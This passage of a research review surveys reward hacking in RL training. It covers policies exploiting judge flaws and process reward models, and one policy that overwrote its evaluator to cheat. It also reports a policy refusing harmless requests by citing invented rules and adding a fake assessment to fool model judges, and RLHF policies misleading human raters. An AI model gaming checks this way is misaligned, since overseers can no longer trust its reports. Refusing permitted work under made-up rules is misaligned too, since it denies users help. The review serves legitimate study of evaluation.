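Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage with the perfect checker, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. If a common trigger tends to appear in wrong answers, the average is negative and rewarding the trigger makes accuracy collapse. If the average is positive, accuracy rises for a while and then levels off, because the checker soon accepts everything. Rare triggers with a negative average tend to disappear before they do harm.

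The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off too early. Other versions accepted such answers only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. These versions made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to err consistently in one direction.

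#### How far the distinction holds for real judges

Gupta and Joshi's survey concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The best evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues' planted flaws in simple arithmetic, and the survey extends the idea to less controlled studies. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

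Results with real judges mostly fit this account. In one experiment, 10 runs differed only in their random seed, and 5 of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so chance partly determines whether a policy finds a flaw. By contrast, incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, because the policy did not learn to exploit what the tests missed.

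A medical experiment in the survey gives an example closer to persuasion. A weak judge marked answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

The judge's error rate still matters, at least roughly. In one comparison, training against judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training against judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

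### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the text that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predict the first exploit from a pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × false acceptance rate for the pattern.

A pattern's exposure is the number of times per step that the judge initially rewards it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the policy should learn the first pattern sooner.

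The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and seven judges that could see the correct answer. They looked for 14 patterns, nearly all from Huang and colleagues' tests, such as a lone bracket or an unsupported claim that the answer is right. On its own, the policy produced only 19 answers out of 174,760 that matched any pattern, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which they had replaced with the patterns in varying amounts.

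A pattern counted as exploited if the share of wrong answers that contained it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Prediction based on | First exploits predicted, out of 12 | Chance that an exploited pattern outranks an unexploited one |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 97.4% |
| False acceptance rate | 6 | 93.7% |
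| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 | 84.7% |

The last column covers only the 24 runs with the four main judges. In those runs, the false acceptance rate alone is a good guide to which patterns are dangerous. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which of them comes first. The 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs shared three starting policies.

In a stricter test of six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. In another four runs, a rule blocked one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, and the false acceptance rate did so in none.

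The study also offers a better explanation of why one of Huang and colleagues' judges became easier to exploit after training, even though it also became more accurate. Lyu and colleagues found that the trained judge accepted a lone opening bracket on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the untrained version. With the same starting policies and hard problems, the trained judge was vulnerable in all three runs and the untrained judge in only one. Among newer judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems and Qwen3.8-27B on none.

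Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern with a higher false acceptance rate later replaced the first exploit, because by then an answer had to be accepted more often than that exploit to gain an advantage.

#### Hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The two runs in each of 12 pairs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. A policy exploited its judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none.

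The advantage formula explains why. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

#### Limits of the prediction

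The planted patterns made exploitation far more likely than it would normally be with this policy. The policy's natural exposure was below 0.03, whereas every pattern that was exploited first in a main run had an exposure of at least 1.92. The policies collected at least 234 rewards for a pattern before they began exploiting it. At the natural rate, collecting that many would take around 8,000 steps, although the rate would rise if training reinforced the pattern. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

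Other policies find such flaws unaided, as the 7-billion-parameter policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment did after about 450 steps. Exposure can help a developer rank known flaws, but it requires a list of patterns to look for. None of the 14 patterns here contains a real attempt at the problem. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether exposure also predicts subtler errors, such as a convenient misreading of the question.

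### High process rewards with almost no correct answers

Process reward models score each step of a solution. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy therefore needs real reasoning to satisfy them. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using two process reward models and no reward for correct final answers.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary describes both runs as reaching rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

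Tiwari and colleagues attribute the two policies' different exploits to what each reward model measures. The Skywork model estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the policy rewarded with its last-step score learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. The Qwen model scores each step on whether it contains a mistake, and the policy rewarded with its lowest step score learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned full marks because it contains no mistake.

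To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. They attribute the rest of the gain to content, but that doesn't mean the reasoning was better. The reward model may also have favoured mathematical content that looked relevant but didn't lead to the right answer.

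A solution can therefore contain many plausible steps and still exploit a judge, so this experiment is closer to persuasion than the tests with brackets are. But AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy. It had few correct answers to learn from, so the experiment can't show how much ability the training destroyed. Gupta and Joshi cite a run on easier problems in which using a process reward model to score whole answers lowered a policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%.

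Resisting one kind of attack didn't protect the Qwen reward model from another. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954 but did not raise the Qwen model's. However, a policy trained against the Qwen model got full marks from it in fewer than 100 steps.

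### Misleading human raters

In these runs, a person or an answer key could still detect the failure. A policy might also learn to mislead whoever evaluates it afterwards as it learns to satisfy the reward in training, which would be more serious.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people as the evaluators. They trained one policy to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards came from models of human ratings for the reading task and from the two simplest tests for each programming problem. They chose simple tests because a pilot study found that people also check programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each reading answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

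People approved the policies' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although its correctness barely improved. On the reading task, their false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers on the reading task were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

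These percentages are now doubtful. *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a comment on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, Wen still considers the setup realistic. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect is.

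*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence for such an effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading selections of true facts also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

### Exploits that also work on the evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that an exploit can carry over when the evaluators are language models. The researchers used everyday requests with no answer key, such as one for a short essay on good habits. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, treating its scores from 0 to 9 as the truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges scored directly, while others reasoned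 first, having learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

The researchers then trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps, with rewards from one judge at a time. The gold judge scored the trained policies on 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the full 9 points from those judges. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

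Training with the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to go much better. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the policies were improving.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy trained from Llama was refusing harmless requests by citing invented rules, then adding text presented as an outside assessment that approved the refusal. It did so consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already warned about answers designed to win high scores, and rewriting the instructions to target this behaviour did not help.

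The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, and 39.1% on hard prompts. The Qwen policies did not reach the same level, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce such a successful exploit.

In a smaller experiment, a reasoning judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The Llama policy then scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policy added requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request.

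The exploit carried over even though GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training and the benchmark used different requests and a different judging method. A second model judge is therefore not necessarily an independent check on the first. But a person would easily see that a refusal is not an essay, so these outputs are persuasive only to models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, and the study doesn't show whether the strongest current judges would accept the same outputs.

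#### Distillation, rubrics and reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what made the difference. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
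| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict the gold scores of the policies trained against it. The 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14B judge did, yet training against it produced policies with far higher gold scores. Giving the judges rubrics, lists of marking criteria that the gold judge wrote for each request, improved agreement but did not change the training outcome.

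Distillation, or learning from the gold judge's reasoning, was the deciding factor, but the length of that reasoning also mattered. The 8B judge in the last row wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score. Versions that had learned from shorter reasoning wrote about 200 or 43 tokens, and the policies trained against them had lower gold scores on average. The 43-token version was more vulnerable to ordinary exploitation than the 200-token version.

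Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical to its effectiveness. Distillation may also pass on the gold judge's weaknesses, in which case a policy that learns to fool the smaller judge will fool the larger one too. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also lacks human ratings from the first several hundred steps, which might have shown whether the policies improved before they found the exploit.

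## Proofs and papers with no short answer to check

When a maths problem has a numerical answer, researchers can catch a judge's mistakes by checking that answer against a key. They can't do this with a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. Valid and invalid proofs end with the same sentence, so the judge has to find the difference in the steps.

Take the claim that if 12 divides the square of a whole number n, then 12 also divides n. A short proof might run as follows:

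> Suppose that 12 divides n². Then 3 and 4 both divide n². Since 3 divides n², it divides n, and in the same way 4 divides n. As 3 and 4 have no common factor, 12 divides n.

The claim holds for n = 12, 24 and 36 but fails for n = 6, because 12 divides 6² = 36 but not 6. The mistake is in the words "in the same way". A prime number that divides n² must also divide n, but 4 isn't prime. A careless reader is likely to accept this step because it looks the same as the correct one before it. The last sentence is also sound, so a reader who checks only the end of the proof will miss the mistake.

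Longer proofs are harder to judge. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps and rejects any proof to which it objects, it will reject about 10% of valid ten-step proofs and about 40% of valid fifty-step proofs. The judge can avoid this by letting small gaps pass, but a gap that looks small can invalidate every page that depends on it.

Software can check a proof written in a formal language, but many proofs exist only in ordinary prose. Models readily write prose that hides a gap in the reasoning. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues report that models often produce "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs" when they fail to solve a problem. Nobody had told the models to deceive, so these are natural errors.

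### How often judges accept invalid proofs

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as judges of 888 model-written proofs. The problems came from university courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end, because a harmless slip in notation often comes before the mistake that matters. They distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix.

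One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. The argument is that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and must therefore be a circle, so the circle is the shortest. The expert marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of argument would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number: every other one is smaller than its square, so if there is a largest, it must be 1. The theorem about the circle is true, so a judge looking for a counterexample would not have found one. The proof also contained a sign error several steps earlier, which the expert marked as recoverable.

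The table shows six of the judges. The last column is a score out of 100 that also takes account of the judge's reasons for rejecting a proof.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Score on invalid proofs, including reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1 |
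| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0 |

If half of a generator's proofs were valid, a proof accepted by GPT-5.5 would have a 75% chance of being valid, and one accepted by Claude Opus 4.8 would have a 61% chance.

These rates probably exaggerate how often the judges would accept an ordinary invalid proof. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a 35-billion-parameter model gave inconsistent verdicts and dropped those that were easy for it to judge. The scoring instructions also count a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors at all, so some "invalid" proofs may contain only a repairable slip. The experts were told not to trust the model-written assessments they could see as they worked, but these might still have influenced them.

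GPT-5.5 accepted the fewest invalid proofs, but it rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

A model that rarely makes a certain kind of error can still miss it when judging. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only 2 of its 94 failures were structural, meaning that the argument was incomplete or referred to the wrong earlier step. But 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted as a judge had structural errors. Still, on 31 problems used for both tasks, models that were better at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

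### A correct verdict for the wrong reason

A judge can reject an invalid proof because it objects to a valid step, while missing the real gap. Its verdict is then correct by luck, and an author who followed its critique would revise the wrong step.

To detect this, Kong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare each critique with the expert's notes, and it agreed with human markers 96.7% of the time. A judge that rejected an invalid proof got full credit for finding all the relevant errors, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones or adding minor false complaints, and 0.5 for giving poor reasons. A wrong verdict scored 0.

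The overall score is the harmonic mean of the results on valid and invalid proofs, which stays low if either result is low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, 65.1, and GPT-5.5 had the best score on verdicts alone, 76.0. Taking the reasons into account lowered the score on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points.

The drop understates the problem, because a rejection for poor reasons still earns half credit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs and scored 55.8 on them, an average credit of 0.79 per correct rejection. Up to 42% of its correct rejections could have had poor reasons, but it is also possible that none did and that most had incomplete reasons.

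The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning and tested it on 94 other proofs. Rewarding good reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, but the test was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

More training data helped further, and the final version accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. This requirement reduced the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, and the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had been independent, almost no invalid proofs would have passed.

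A proof is easier to judge with a known proof to consult, although a valid proof may take a different route and a new theorem has no published proof. The judge in *TCS-BENCH*, a cheap model called Gemini 3.1 Flash, is given the published proof and checks the new one four times. It accepts the new proof if at least three checks are favourable. Its verdicts matched those of experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of them correct. The researchers seem to have tuned its prompt on the same 100 proofs, which would inflate the result.

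### Smaller judges and better prompts

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. The judges marked model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the same solutions.

Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper puts the gap between small and frontier models at about 10%. The gap in consistency (the share of proofs on which a judge gave the same verdict three times) was larger, up to about 25%.

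The small models were less accurate than the frontier models mostly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

Both kinds of model look better here than on the university-level proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's results work out to a balanced accuracy of 71.5%. That test used more advanced mathematics, and its selection favoured proofs that are hard to judge, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed to the gap.

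Naik and colleagues read some of the flawed proofs that judges had accepted and found two common failures. In the first, the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, as Qwen2.5-72B had done with the claim that two primes with an even sum must both be odd. In the second, the judge identified that a justification was missing, invented one, and gave the proof credit for it.

Simply demanding strictness was not a good remedy. One prompt that required a strict check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because the model rejected many correct proofs. The researchers suggest that judges checking each step in isolation missed other parts of the proof that resolved apparent problems.

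The researchers then used Anthropic's Claude Code to search for prompts that look for different kinds of error. It found 12. For 137 of 140 invalid proofs, at least one of these prompts led gpt-oss-120b to identify the error correctly. The strictest single prompt caught only 108. Another prompt used the judge's habit of filling gaps by telling it to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed real repairs. The 137 is approximate because a language model wrote the descriptions of the errors and they checked only 15 of them.

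With these prompts, the small model could find most of the errors, but rejecting a proof whenever the model objected under any prompt would discard too many correct proofs. Even a single prompt could lead it to reject up to 37.3% of them. The final method therefore runs 12 checks with eight different prompts and accepts the proof if at least eight checks are favourable.

On ProofBench, one of the three datasets, voting raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. That put it ahead of the frontier models in accuracy. The researchers had tuned the prompts on gpt-oss-120b, so the benefit carried over to a different model. But the small model checked each proof 12 times and the frontier models checked it once, so the comparison doesn't show that they would judge equally well with the same number of checks.

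### Checking each step separately

A judge that reads a whole proof at once can accept a false statement because the text around it looks rigorous. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tries to prevent this by making the judge write out the missing detail for every step:

1. The judge splits the proof into steps that each make one claim, and copies the original wording.
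2. It expands each step without changing the author's line of argument. It lists separately what the step takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from outside sources, and which routine facts it uses.
3. For every outside theorem, it writes down the exact statement, gives a proof or a precise source, and checks that the theorem applies.
4. It marks the step "verified" if the expanded argument is complete, and "flawed" only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. Otherwise the step stays "open".
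5. It re-examines every supposed flaw, and returns the step to "open" if the objection was only about wording or convention.
6. It accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

An unjustified step counts against the proof even if the judge can't show that the step is false. This reverses the habit of giving the author the benefit of the doubt.

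Sun tested the method on 21 AI-generated proofs for problems from First Proof, a set that mathematicians drew from their current research. Experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. A judge got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs judged correctly (of 11) | Invalid proofs judged correctly (of 10) |
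|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4 reading the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 reading sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-level checking | 8 | 10 |

All three simpler methods repeatedly accepted an invalid proof that claimed a contradiction from calculating the same quantity in two ways, one giving 1 or −1 and the other giving 0. The 0 came from a supposed general rule about how the Euler characteristic changes between a space and another space that covers it twice. The rule doesn't hold for the infinite spaces in this proof, but it was stated with formal-sounding conditions, and the algebra that followed was correct. Step-level checking exposed the error because the judge had to justify the rule.

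The three valid proofs the method did not accept relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one case, experts assume that a certain kind of group has an extra property, but the judge did not make that assumption. When Sun supplied the reference solution, the judge accepted the proof.

The advantage over simpler methods is uncertain. Reading sentence by sentence also gave 18 correct judgments out of 21, and the two methods' scores on invalid proofs differed by one. A judge that accepts 26% of invalid proofs would still have a 5% chance of rejecting all of them in a set of ten.

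Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that its training data included discussions of these problems, which are public. If so, the same concern applies to the GPT-5.4 results, even though Sun discarded runs whose records showed that the model had come across First Proof material.

These papers use opposite names for the same error. Kong and colleagues call an invalid proof that the judge accepts a false positive. Sun and Naik and colleagues call it a false negative, and use "false positive" for a valid proof that the judge rejects.

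### Proposing errors and validating them

Sun's judge has to find errors without inventing them. OSVerify, the method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), uses separate agents to look for errors and to check the objections raised. The idea is that checking a specific objection is a much narrower task than searching the whole solution for an unknown error.

The first agent, the proposer, breaks the solution into parts and lists possible errors, naming the claim or step involved in each and explaining why it might invalidate the solution. The list should include at least one real, serious error for as many invalid solutions as possible, so false alarms matter less at this stage. The second agent, the validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and classifies the error as unreal, minor or substantial. Taking several votes on each error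 makes the classification more reliable.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, summarises the tests, which measured the share of invalid solutions each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The table instead shows the share accepted, with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model.

| Method | Putnam100 (58 invalid, 50 valid) | Hard2Verify (163 invalid, 37 valid) | FirstProof-Eval (59 invalid, 35 valid) |
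|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

A figure of 100% means the single judge could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. OSVerify was clearly better than voting on all three sets, and still better when both used the same amount of computation. It still accepted about two in five invalid solutions to the research problems, but the researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, to imitate problems that a judge can't reliably assess.

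The exact percentages are uncertain. With 35 or 37 valid solutions, the 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection, so how the judge treats a single valid proof can change the result considerably.

The validator can also check errors that other methods propose. Adding it to a debate between several agents raised the share of invalid solutions rejected on Hard2Verify from 71.2% to 80.8%, with no wrong rejections allowed.

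#### Errors that the newest models missed

Liu also describes cases involving models from late 2026. In one, three mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Codex with GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, checked an early draft in twelve separate rounds without finding a mistake. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs for the three passages affected by the mistake.

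In another case, OSVerify found a serious error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and Codex had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof.

It also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held after revision.

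Liu counts OSVerify among "our systems" and is an author of the Manin proof. These examples are selected successes, with no count of false alarms. They show that even the newest models can repeatedly pass a flawed proof, but not how often this happens. They also don't show that the two-agent design was responsible for these successes, since a thirteenth ordinary check might also have found the error in the Manin draft.

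### Provers that check their own proofs

Separating the judge from the author is especially important when both are the same model. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in early versions of a system that writes proofs for open research problems. A model that wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to accept its own argument. Checking the proof in a separate call hid the earlier reasoning, but the model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, as expected from the research on shared errors. The paper doesn't give error rates for these early versions.

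Some proofs also relied on invented support. The researchers report that a "high percentage" of citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had problems, such as citing a source for a theorem it didn't contain. In other cases, the model changed the problem without saying so, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. Every step of such a proof can be valid, so a judge that checks only the steps will find nothing wrong.

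The finished verifier therefore begins by comparing the theorem word for word with the original problem. It then checks that the proof is complete, looks up each citation, examines the logical structure, and applies any extra rules from experts. It checks every step in detail only if the proof passes all of these tests.

With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but this figure is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, not the false acceptance rate.

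The result is still impressive because valid proofs were apparently rare. If nearly all of the 197 rejected candidates were invalid, even a judge that accepted only 5% of invalid proofs would have accepted about ten of them on average. Evidently, one model can fill both roles and still be reliable in what it accepts if the checks are separate and specific. But 17 is a small number, and many of the candidates were attempts at the same problems. The result also doesn't show how many valid proofs the verifier rejected.

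### Fabricated research papers

An empirical paper can argue soundly from invented evidence. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about AI that reported experiments nobody had carried out, and three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. GPT-5 wrote the papers to deceive, but it knew nothing about the reviewers and didn't revise the papers in response to their scores.

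To decide what score counted as an acceptance, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used two cut-offs. The first matched the reviewers' acceptance rate to the conference's, and the second was the score above which a paper had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by humans.

The model reviewers accepted up to 82.0% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the papers presented their results. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. This is the reverse of rejecting a proof for the wrong reason, because the critique gave a good reason to reject but the score didn't reflect it. A system that uses only the score would therefore miss the integrity concerns.

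Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they asked the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review, and in the other, they asked them only to detect it. Both helped marginally, and detection was barely better than chance.

Part of this failure comes from the task itself. The reviewers saw only the paper and couldn't run code or inspect data, and a plausible invented number looks the same as a real one. A human reviewer with the same information might also miss it. But that doesn't excuse the high scores the reviewers gave to papers they had already raised concerns about.

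Adding more reviewers of the same kind would probably not solve the problem. The paper proves that averaging independent reviews quickly brings the decision into line with the reviewers' long-run average score, but that doesn't help if they all overrate a fabricated paper.

The 82.0% figure is the highest rate the researchers observed, not an average. It is also not an estimate for the models of late 2026, because the reviewers in this experiment date from 2025.

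The problem also occurs, in a milder form, with honest papers. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Zeng and colleagues reworded the abstracts of real papers without adding evidence. Most model reviewers lowered their scores on average, but they tended to raise the scores of papers they had originally rated poorly. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean. If an accident of wording made a paper's first score unusually low, almost any rewording would tend to raise it, even if the new wording was no more persuasive.

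## Which safeguards reduce false acceptance

The models that reviewed the fabricated papers received only the text. Several remedies improve a judge that still receives only text, such as correcting for length, adding judges from other model families, training on empty answers, calibrating the cut-off after selection, and checking proofs step by step. Others change the evidence given to the judge, the wrong answers it trains on, how the judge and generator interact, or what the system does when the verdict is uncertain.

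### Evidence from outside the text

A program that repeats a calculation gets the same result however convincing the explanation around it is. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses this kind of check to filter candidate solutions before a process reward model or generative verifier scores them. A small language model reads each solution and writes code that repeats its calculations. The system runs the code and discards the solution if the results disagree. For example, if a solution gives 568 as the sum of 237 and 321, the code returns 558 and the system discards the solution.

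Given 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, a 1-billion-parameter generative verifier with this filter chose better answers than an 8-billion-parameter verifier without it. Writing the filter's code took about 611 tokens per solution, compared with 4,431 for the verifier's critiques, so the filter added only 14% to the tokens used for judging.

The filter helped most on medium-difficulty problems that involve a lot of calculation. Accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest problems. The filter can't restore a correct solution that it wrongly discards. Because the code follows the solution's reasoning, a solution that misreads the question but calculates correctly will usually pass.

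For programming tasks, the outside evidence is usually a set of tests, and Gupta and Joshi describe how much this evidence depends on the tests' quality. When researchers made the test set for HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, 80 times larger, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, an attacker with several attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Language models do not reliably write better tests. In one study, 61.9% of the tests they wrote were defective and rejected the correct fix.

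The generator must also be unable to alter the tests. In one training run, a policy that could overwrite the program evaluating it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

#### Formal proof

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Nobody had yet understood the proof, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), so the certification can't have rested on a persuasive argument. It rested on four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before the certification:

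1. The formal statement is right. It came from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. The communities put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
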